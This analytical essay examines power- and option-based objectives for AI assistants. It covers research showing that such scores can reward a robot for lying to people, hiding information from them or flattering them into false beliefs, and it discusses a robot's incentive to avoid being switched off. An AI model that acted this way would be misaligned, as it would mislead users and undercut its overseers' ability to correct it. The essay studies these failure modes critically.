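A lie can raise the score too, even when every label is right. Suppose she can undo a wrong press, and each wrong press reduces the value of success by 1%. The modelled person with β = 3 becomes careless because she loses so little by a mistake. If she doesn't rule out buttons she has already tried, she needs about seven presses on average. The robot could tell her, falsely, that the panel locks after one press. She would then choose more carefully and be right the first time 74% of the time. Even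 if she became careless again as soon as she saw that the panel hadn't locked, W would rise from 2.84 to 2.95 bits. The modelled carelessness is exaggerated, since hardly anyone needs seven attempts at a labelled panel. But people do take more care when they have more to lose by a mistake, so such a lie could work on them.

### Two people who do better with false beliefs

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make them less able to attain their goals. They illustrate this with two perfectly rational people, each of whom has one goal and can either cooperate or defect:

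| What they do | First person's chance | Second person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does best by doing the opposite of the other. If they predict each other correctly, one defects and the other cooperates, and their chances are 1 and 1/3, respectively. But if the robot convinces each of them that the other will defect, both cooperate and each has a chance of 3/4.

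The robot's reward gives most weight to whoever has the least power. With ζ = 2 and the other settings at their simplest, the robot gets −10 when the two people have true beliefs and about −3.6 when it deceives them both. Heitzig and Potham write that the better total "might justify" the manipulation. The person who would have defected could reasonably disagree, because the lie lowers her chance from 1 to 3/4.

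In this example, the robot can only choose what the two people believe. If it could hold them to a promise to cooperate, each would have the same 3/4 chance without deception. The example therefore proves that the score allows lying, but not that lying would be the best choice for a robot with more ways to help. If people caught the robot lying, they would also be less likely to trust its labels and promises later, which gives it a reason to be honest when they are likely to find out.

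The 2026 paper repeats the prediction as a hypothesis but doesn't analyze it formally. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such effects are undesirable, since the effects would occur only when they increased people's total power as the score measures it.

### A penalty for the gap between belief and fact

As a possible remedy, both papers suggest reducing the robot's reward in proportion to the "Shannon divergence" between people's beliefs about others' behaviour and the robot's predictions. A divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Heitzig and Potham intend the penalty to discourage lies about what other people are likely to do, and to encourage the robot to share its model of human behaviour with the people it models.

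The penalty would apply to the two people in the example, since each expects the other to defect but both cooperate. Its strength as a deterrent to lying would depend on details the designer has to choose, such as the divergence. One common divergence is infinite when someone is certain of something false, so no gain could outweigh the penalty. Another never exceeds 1 bit, so a large enough gain still would.

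The penalty doesn't apply to false beliefs about objects or about the robot's own plans. The swapped labels and the lie about the locking panel create no gap, because neither concerns what another person will do. A designer could extend the penalty to everything a person believes, but correcting the labels and rewiring the buttons would still score the same, since both close the gap completely.

Closing the gap isn't always good for her, either. Suppose she wrongly thinks her neighbour would refuse to help. The robot could close the gap by introducing them or by turning the neighbour against her. W might give it a reason to prefer the introduction, but the penalty would not.

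Another difficulty is that the robot can compare her beliefs only with its own predictions, not with the facts. If she knows her neighbour well and the robot doesn't, the penalty gives the robot a reason to talk her out of a true belief.

### Hiding information from someone with the same goal

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an assistant with exactly the person's own goal, rather than a score for her options, would sometimes limit what she sees.

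In their model, a person and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Each may observe things that the other can't. An action by the assistant *interferes with observations* if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person more information. This definition excludes cases where the assistant leaves the person uninformed because it has something more useful to do.

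An assistant that shares a person's goal often does better by being open with her. In one example, an assistant tries to install software on a computer that doesn't record errors, and the installation works half the time. If the person then runs an experiment, she gains 1 point if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. If she doesn't know whether it's there, her best choice is not to run the experiment, which scores 0. If the assistant first turns the error log back on, she runs the experiment only when it will work and gains half a point on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere.

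An assistant that knows something the person doesn't may have to hide options from her. Suppose she is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other programs. If it can't talk to her but can remove items from the list, the best it can do is hide the versions that won't work. On a panel of buttons, this would be like covering the labels of the ones with broken contacts.

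Whether the shorter list gives her less information depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it hides exactly the versions that won't work, she learns something from the list that she couldn't have seen for herself. Emmons and colleagues prove that if interference is judged this way, by the assistant's whole policy, at least one best pair of policies for her and the assistant involves no interference. The assistant also doesn't need to hide individual items if it can send her messages without giving anything up and she understands them. They doubt that messages remove the problem in practice, because sending them takes time and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

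An assistant may also interfere to find out what someone wants. In another example, a person chooses between two computers. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, and a little about the make of processor. If both computers have ordinary processors, her choice reveals only her minor preference. The assistant can make one of them look like a graphics machine, learn from which one she picks, and use that when it later chooses for her. This misleads her about the current choice. The incentive depends on her picking whatever looks best at the moment, and it goes away if she and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions.

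Human error creates a third incentive, even when neither side has private information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual lists the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better, so with the summary she expects the better one to be worth 4. If she makes random errors with β = 1, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The difference is less than 2%, but Emmons and colleagues prove that for every value of β, withholding information is best in some situation.

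In another simulation, a person chose among products. She could see one feature of each product, and the assistant could see another. Hiding a product let the assistant pass on what it knew, but it also kept her from seeing that product's feature. The more private information the assistant had, the more reason it had to interfere with what she saw.

Emmons and colleagues call all this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, so she becomes less certain but not systematically wrong. A resident who doesn't know the policy could end up systematically wrong. Emmons and colleagues prove that these incentives exist in some situations, but don't estimate how common the incentives are. Their proofs concern an assistant that shares one person's reward, so they don't apply directly to a robot that maximises W across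 many possible goals. But such a robot also gains when a fallible person chooses better, so it could have the same reason to give her the summary and withhold the manual.

### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about beliefs from conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service of Anthropic, an AI company where two of the four authors work. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Losing a skill or deferring to someone else doesn't count by itself.

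A transcript rarely reveals what a person's values are, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. They rated it as none, mild, moderate or severe:

- *Reality distortion potential:* the conversation could lead someone to a false belief, for example if the assistant confirms a delusion.
- *Value judgement distortion potential:* she hands moral judgements over to the assistant, such as whether she is a good person.
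- *Action distortion potential:* she hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to her partner.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small language model screened out plainly irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read only summaries of groups of similar conversations. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. The screening kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept.

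| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that someone had adopted a false belief | 0.048%, about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that someone had acted against her values | 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |

Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer than for reality distortion, but occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

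Most often, the assistant flattered people by agreeing with what they already believed, and it rarely invented things outright. In one group of conversations, it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was spying on the user. In another, people sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

These figures are rough. Sharma and colleagues think the rates of actual distortion are probably underestimates, because most of a conversation's consequences come after it ends and people don't mention false beliefs they never recognise. But the rating model sometimes made mistakes, and the study had no comparison group to show what the same people would have believed without an assistant. It covered only one company's service, and about 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so other assistants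 may have very different rates.

A count of physical options would miss these cases. Someone who comes to believe that her colleagues are spying on her can still phone them, go to work or ask a friend for a second opinion. The person who sent the assistant's message could have written her own. The same sequences of actions are available before and after the conversation, and they lead to the same physical states. If a person then resigns or ends a relationship, she does lose some options, but the count would fall by the same amount if she had made that decision with a clear view of the facts. Sharma and colleagues make a related point in saying that their definition "concerns outcomes, not capacities".

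W could reflect part of the harm, because a good enough human model would predict that someone who believes she is under surveillance will fail at goals such as keeping her job. But W adds up her chances of achieving each goal she might have, so it doesn't change if the assistant talks her into a different goal she is equally able to pursue. If a drafted message gets the reply she asked for, it counts as a success under W even if she later feels the words weren't hers.

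The penalty on the gap between belief and fact is closer to what happened, because reality distortion most often concerned what other people think and feel. An assistant that tells someone her partner is secretly in love with her, or plotting against her, also gives her a belief about how that partner will behave. To apply the penalty, the assistant would need to predict the partner's behavior accurately, but it usually has only her side of the story. If its prediction is based on its own flattering account, it will detect no gap to penalize.

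Designers also can't rely on users to report the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their values, partly because those signs included regret. But their ratings were above average when they had adopted a false belief, as one would expect if they hadn't noticed. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program trained to predict which responses are better, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the responses it scored highest neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of disempowering ones.

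## Options that nobody understands yet

Suppose a village lies beside a forest whose plants could yield 100 medicines. The villagers know how to make ten of them. Nobody has discovered the other 90. A robot could clear the forest and build a greenhouse for the ten known plants and one new one, which it would teach the villagers to use. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate the main objection to counting only deliberate options:

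| | Before clearing | After clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate options | 10 | 11 |
| Physical options | 100 | 11 |

A robot that maximised deliberate options would clear the forest. A robot that maximised W would also clear it if its human model predicted that the villagers would never find the undiscovered medicines, because W would rise from about 3.3 bits to 3.5. The villagers would probably not complain, since they would have a new medicine and would not know what they had lost.

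### Reasons to keep what nobody can name

In *The Case for Freedom*, which FEE published in 1960, the economist Friedrich Hayek bases his argument for freedom on the fact that nobody can know in advance which attempts will succeed or what people will want later. A society should therefore leave room for attempts that nobody can yet justify. A freedom that only one person in a million uses may benefit the majority more than one that everybody uses, because others can take up what that person discovers. Hayek also imagines a society that permits only actions recommended by the best accepted knowledge. Its members might learn to predict the result of everything they did, and progress would then stop because they would have nothing unexpected to learn from.

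This is a good reason not to clear the forest just because its remaining medicines are unknown. But it doesn't put a value on any of them. Hayek says only that freedom will do more good than harm "on balance". That is a claim about how societies develop, and he offers no way to measure it. His argument also depends on people being able to try things. If the robot fenced off the forest forever, the medicines would still exist, but nobody would learn anything from them.

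Hayek goes further, claiming that there would be little case for liberty if people knew everything, including their own future wants. Econlib (2017) objects that a strong case would remain. Someone who knows exactly what she wants can still resent being stopped from getting it. Ignorance is therefore one reason to protect options, but not necessarily the only one.

In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter (2021) gives a reason that doesn't depend on future discoveries. He argues that if freedom is valuable as such, how much of it a person has matters apart from the value of the particular things she is free to do. He calls this freedom's *non-specific value*. A measure of freedom in this sense can't give an option more weight for being more useful. Carter also answers the objection that any way of dividing actions into countable units already favours some values. He replies that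 a designer may choose units for ethical reasons, as long as the resulting measure contains no ethical terms. Counting physical movements would meet that condition.

Carter's conclusion depends on the premise that freedom is valuable as such, which someone who cares only about health could reject. The conclusion also doesn't determine how much the loss of 90 unknown options should weigh against one medicine that could save a child this winter.

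One of Garnett's reasons for valuing options non-specifically is fallibility, since other options insure us against being wrong about which one is best. Suppose someone is sure that a blue car is her best way to travel. If she is wrong, a train is more likely to help her than a red car, because whatever is wrong with the blue car is probably wrong with the red one too. This supports keeping options that differ from the known ones. If the 90 undiscovered medicines were all slightly different cough syrups, losing them would matter much less than losing 90 very different medicines.

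### Menus and future tastes

Economists have a formal account of why someone might keep an option without knowing whether she will want it. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979), a person chooses a set of options now and picks one item from it later, as if choosing a restaurant before choosing a dish. She has a *preference for flexibility* if she considers every set at least as good as any of its subsets. She may also prefer a menu with both soup and fish to a menu with either dish alone. If she knew which dish she would want, a menu with only that dish would be just as good as one with both.

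Kreps proves that if such preferences satisfy certain conditions, she chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. In the notation of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, the value of a menu x is

V(x) = Σ max U(b, s)

The sum runs over s, the ways her tastes might turn out. For each s, she picks the menu item b she would then like best, and U is how much she would like it.

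Dekel and colleagues show that a plain count of options fits this theory. Suppose someone always prefers a menu with more drinks on it, whatever they are. Either of these lists of possible future tastes would explain her choices:

| Drink | Liking under three possible tastes, list A | Liking under three possible tastes, list B |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Coffee | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
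| Juice | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

With list A, any menu of one drink is worth 4, any menu of two is worth 5, and any menu of three is worth 6. With list B, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Longer menus are worth more with both lists, so a person who only counts options behaves like someone who thinks that any of them might turn out to be her favourite.

We can't tell from her choices among these menus which list she has in mind. Dekel and colleagues solve this by adding lotteries to the menus, such as a coin toss between coffee and juice. Under fairly mild conditions, we can then infer an essentially unique set of possible future tastes from her choices.

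The theorem doesn't show that anyone *ought* to value flexibility, since it assumes a person who already does. It also requires a menu of known options. The villagers can include a plant they know and have no use for, because they might want it one day, but not a medicine that nobody has thought of.

### Possibilities missing from the list

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, begins with a list of all the ways the world might be. The decision-maker gives each one a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. She compares actions by what they would bring about in each case. Dekel and colleagues explain that the theory takes the list as given, so it has no obvious place for someone who knows her own list is incomplete.

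If a villager has never thought of a medicine that prevents blindness, we can't describe her as giving it a probability of zero. Zero would mean she had considered the possibility and ruled it out. By the usual rule for updating beliefs, no evidence could then change her mind, so she could never discover the medicine.

She could instead add an item called "something I haven't thought of" and give it a probability of, say, 20%. But to compare keeping the forest with clearing it, she also has to say how well each would turn out in that case. She can't work this out from the details because she doesn't know any.

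Dekel and colleagues instead assume that the person knows which actions she can take but not everything that might affect them. In place of unknown events, their model lists the ways she might come to rank those actions. The villagers can name the actions "keep the forest" and "clear the forest." They can also imagine being very glad one day that they kept the forest, even if they can't say why. They can therefore value the forest as a whole without assigning a probability to each medicine in it.

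Nehring (1999) also treats a preference for flexibility as a sign that people anticipate events they can't foresee in detail. In this model, the menu a person ends up with can depend on how the world turns out, as it would for villagers who keep the forest and wait to see what it yields.

It is debatable whether such people are unaware of anything important. If someone can list every way she might come to feel about her actions, she has arguably foreseen all that matters to her choice. Dekel and colleagues leave this open and say that the list may only describe how she behaves. People can also fail to foresee some of their own tastes. Ahn and Sarver compare the options people choose to keep available with the ones they later pick, and work out when the two together imply that someone completely overlooked a taste she later had.

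Kreps assumes that a larger menu is never worse, but Dekel and colleagues drop this assumption for most of their analysis, because extra options can tempt people or make a choice too complicated. For example, one of the undiscovered plants might be addictive.

A robot could use this approach by asking the villagers what they would give up to keep the forest. Their answer would reflect their guess about what the forest contains. But it would also reflect what they want, which a count of options is meant to leave out.

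### Options beyond human concepts

The villagers could understand each of the 90 medicines if someone discovered and explained it. There might be other options that people could not understand even with an explanation. Conitzer (2025), in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that an AI far more intelligent than people would probably have options that people "could not have dreamed of". Because no human can give an example of such an option, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants, and asks which of the ants' instructions would turn out well by the ants' own standards.

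In one of these stories, a fungus spreads through the colonies. The humans are allowed to study it but can act only in ways the ants can recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the others. They could also have developed an antifungal, but that is too far beyond what an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse.

This resembles a machine that gets credit only for options people understand, but someone can choose a result without understanding how it comes about. A patient who knows nothing about anaesthetics can still deliberately choose to have an operation. If ants can want their colony to survive, a count of deliberate options could include its survival, but only if they had some way to ask for it and good reason to expect help. The count would have to leave out results that ants have no concept of, such as living on another planet.

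Protecting what already exists doesn't solve this problem. In another story, the humans must leave the ant hill unchanged but may otherwise do as they see fit, so they fill other planets with laboratories to keep the ants safe. Conitzer suggests that the ants might have liked to live on those planets themselves, even in slightly different hills, but the rule excludes this. In yet another story, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. Conitzer doubts this question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant.

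Conitzer concludes that none of these arrangements seems completely satisfactory. The argument is an analogy, and it assumes that an AI so far beyond people is possible. Conitzer accepts that many researchers have a more modest AI in mind. If people could follow its reasoning after long study and with its help, they could still contribute to decisions. Conitzer isn't confident that they could follow it, and notes that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its development. Whether people could ever learn to use an option is important for a measure of options, because the measure can give partial credit to an option that takes ten years to learn but can't count one that nobody could ever learn as a deliberate option.

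### A limit on losses

One compromise is to forbid large losses of physical options and let the robot maximise deliberate options within that limit. If the robot may destroy at most ten of the original 100 medicines, it can't clear the whole forest. It could build a smaller greenhouse that destroys five undiscovered medicines and adds a new one, leaving 96 physical options and 11 deliberate ones. Or it could study the forest until it found one of the 90 undiscovered medicines and teach the villagers how to make it. That would also give them 11 deliberate options, without destroying any physical ones.

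To apply the limit, the robot must estimate what the forest contains. If its model includes only the ten known medicines, the robot will count no loss from clearing the forest. A designer who is also unaware of the other medicines won't notice the omission. The designer could instead limit the loss of something easier to observe, such as the number of plant species, but this protects medicines only to the extent that the loss of species is correlated with the loss of medicines.

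The limit can fail in several other ways:

- *Trivial replacements.* If the limit applies only to the total, the robot could clear the forest, add its one new medicine and offer bottles in 89 new colours. The total would still be 100. Garnett gives the example of a fridge with 500 identical cans of Coke, which is hardly better than one with 50. The designer could avoid this by protecting each original option separately, as relative reachability does with states.
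- *Repeated small losses.* If each plan may destroy a tenth of whatever is left, fewer than ten of the original medicines could remain after 22 plans. The designer would have to measure losses from a fixed starting point.
- *Emergencies.* If the new plant cures an epidemic that is killing the villagers now, the limit still forbids the robot to clear the forest for it.
- *Dangerous discoveries.* The 90 may include poisons that the villagers would be glad never to find, and the limit protects those too.

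### A discount for the time needed to learn

The other compromise gives partial credit for options that people could learn to use, with less credit the longer the learning would take. Suppose each year of learning multiplies an option's value by 0.9. A medicine that takes ten years to discover and understand then counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 of an option. If all 90 medicines take ten years, together they count as about 31 options. The village starts with a score of about 41, and clearing the forest would reduce it to 11.

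This rule allows trade-offs. The robot could clear the forest if it gave the villagers at least 32 new medicines they could use immediately. The rule also gives the robot a reason to speed up research, because the 90 would count as about 53 if each medicine took five years instead of ten.

Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, also develops measures that account for how accessible each option is, but does so to address weakness of will. Cote also argues that an important part of freedom's value is that people can improve their preferences by learning. The discount omits this benefit, because it includes what the villagers could learn to make but not what they might learn about which medicines are worth having.

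The result depends heavily on a detail that is easy to miss. The figure of 31 assumes that people study all 90 medicines at the same time. If the village has one researcher who takes ten years over each, the last medicine arrives after 900 years:

| How the learning proceeds | What the 90 count as | Score if the forest stays | Score if the robot clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, ten years each | 31.4 | 41.4 | 11 |
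| Two at a time, ten years each | 1.1 | 11.1 | 11 |
| One at a time, ten years each | 0.5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| All at once, 50 years each | 0.5 | 10.5 | 11 |

The robot would clear the forest if there were one researcher, and would leave it alone by a narrow margin if there were two. So this rule gives the least protection to places where people learn slowly, which may be the places where the most remains undiscovered. It also conflicts with Hayek's view that a rare opportunity may be especially precious, since rare discoveries usually take a long time.

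To use the rule, a designer has to know how many undiscovered options there are and how long each would take to learn. Nobody can estimate the learning time for any one medicine that nobody has thought of. The villagers could use their past record, for example one new medicine every ten years, but they may already have made the easiest discoveries. They also have to choose the yearly factor. Even if people studied all 90 at once for ten years, a factor below about 0.64 would make the forest worth less than the one new medicine.

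### Whose understanding counts

So far, "the villagers know" has treated the village as one person. Suppose a patient can make two medicines herself. A herbalist nearby knows how to make these and five more. The remaining three of the ten are known only to a family in the hills, whom the patient has never heard of. Now suppose the herbalist moves to a distant town:

| Whose understanding counts | The patient's options | After the herbalist moves |
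|---|---|---|
| Her own | 2 | 2 |
| Her own and that of advisers she can consult | 7 | 2 |
| Anyone's in society | 10 | 10 |

Only the middle row reflects the loss. If just her own understanding counted, a robot could drive away every doctor in the district without lowering her score. If anyone's understanding counted, the robot could cut her off from all of those doctors and her score would still stay the same.

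It is realistic to count the understanding of an adviser, such as a herbalist, because few people know how their medicines work. But the patient must know that the herbalist exists, be able to reach her in time and have good reason to trust her. The patient also won't ask for protection from a disease she has never heard of, so the herbalist would have to raise the subject.

Prices can also guide people without an adviser. They are Hayek's best-known example of how a free society uses more knowledge than any one person could hold. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* explains, buyers respond sensibly to a shortage without knowing its cause, because the price carries all the information they need. If one of the ten known plants became scarce, its price would rise and some patients would switch to another. But the 90 undiscovered medicines have no price, so the market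 gives nobody a reason to protect them.

The right answer depends on what the count is for. To find out what the patient can do tonight, a designer should include only the advisers the patient can reach tonight. For a decision about whether to clear a forest, it makes more sense to ask what society could learn, since research that takes decades may help people who are not yet born.

### When the only adviser is the machine

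The hardest case is when the robot studies the forest and understands all 90 medicines, but no person does. If we treat the robot as the villagers' adviser and count what it understands, their deliberate options rise from 10 to 100, although none of them has learned anything. The robot then has a good reason to leave the forest standing, but no reason to explain the medicines, because it already gets full credit for them.

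The robot also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because the score would drop back to 10 without it. If its objective includes the score after it is gone, it could prevent this drop either by teaching the villagers or by making itself impossible to switch off, and the second might be easier.

If the robot's understanding doesn't count at all, this incentive disappears, but so does the protection for the forest, because clearing it raises the score from 10 to 11, as in the original example.

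Neither compromise solves the problem, because both need figures that only the robot can supply. If the robot estimated that people would take 50 years to understand each medicine, when they would actually take ten, the discount would lead it to clear the forest. Nobody could check the estimate afterwards, because the plants would be gone.

A more cautious rule would give credit for an option only once people, or an adviser independent of the robot, had tested it, even if they didn't understand how it works. The villagers could give a new medicine to half the patients with a certain fever and see whether those patients recovered faster than the rest. Until then, a separate limit on losses, based on an estimate that didn't come from the robot, could protect the forest. The rule would give the robot a reason to share its knowledge in a form that others could check.

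Tests can still miss what people don't know to look for. In another of Conitzer's stories, humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ant colonies to kill them. The ants see humans keep arriving to kill anteaters, as intended. Some ants die when the humans are too slow, but no ant could connect those deaths with the farms.

Restricting the AI to giving advice would rule out the farms, but Conitzer also describes a case in which humans may only advise the ants. They tell the ants where to find food and which places to avoid, but they can't explain infectious disease, so the fungus kills the ants.
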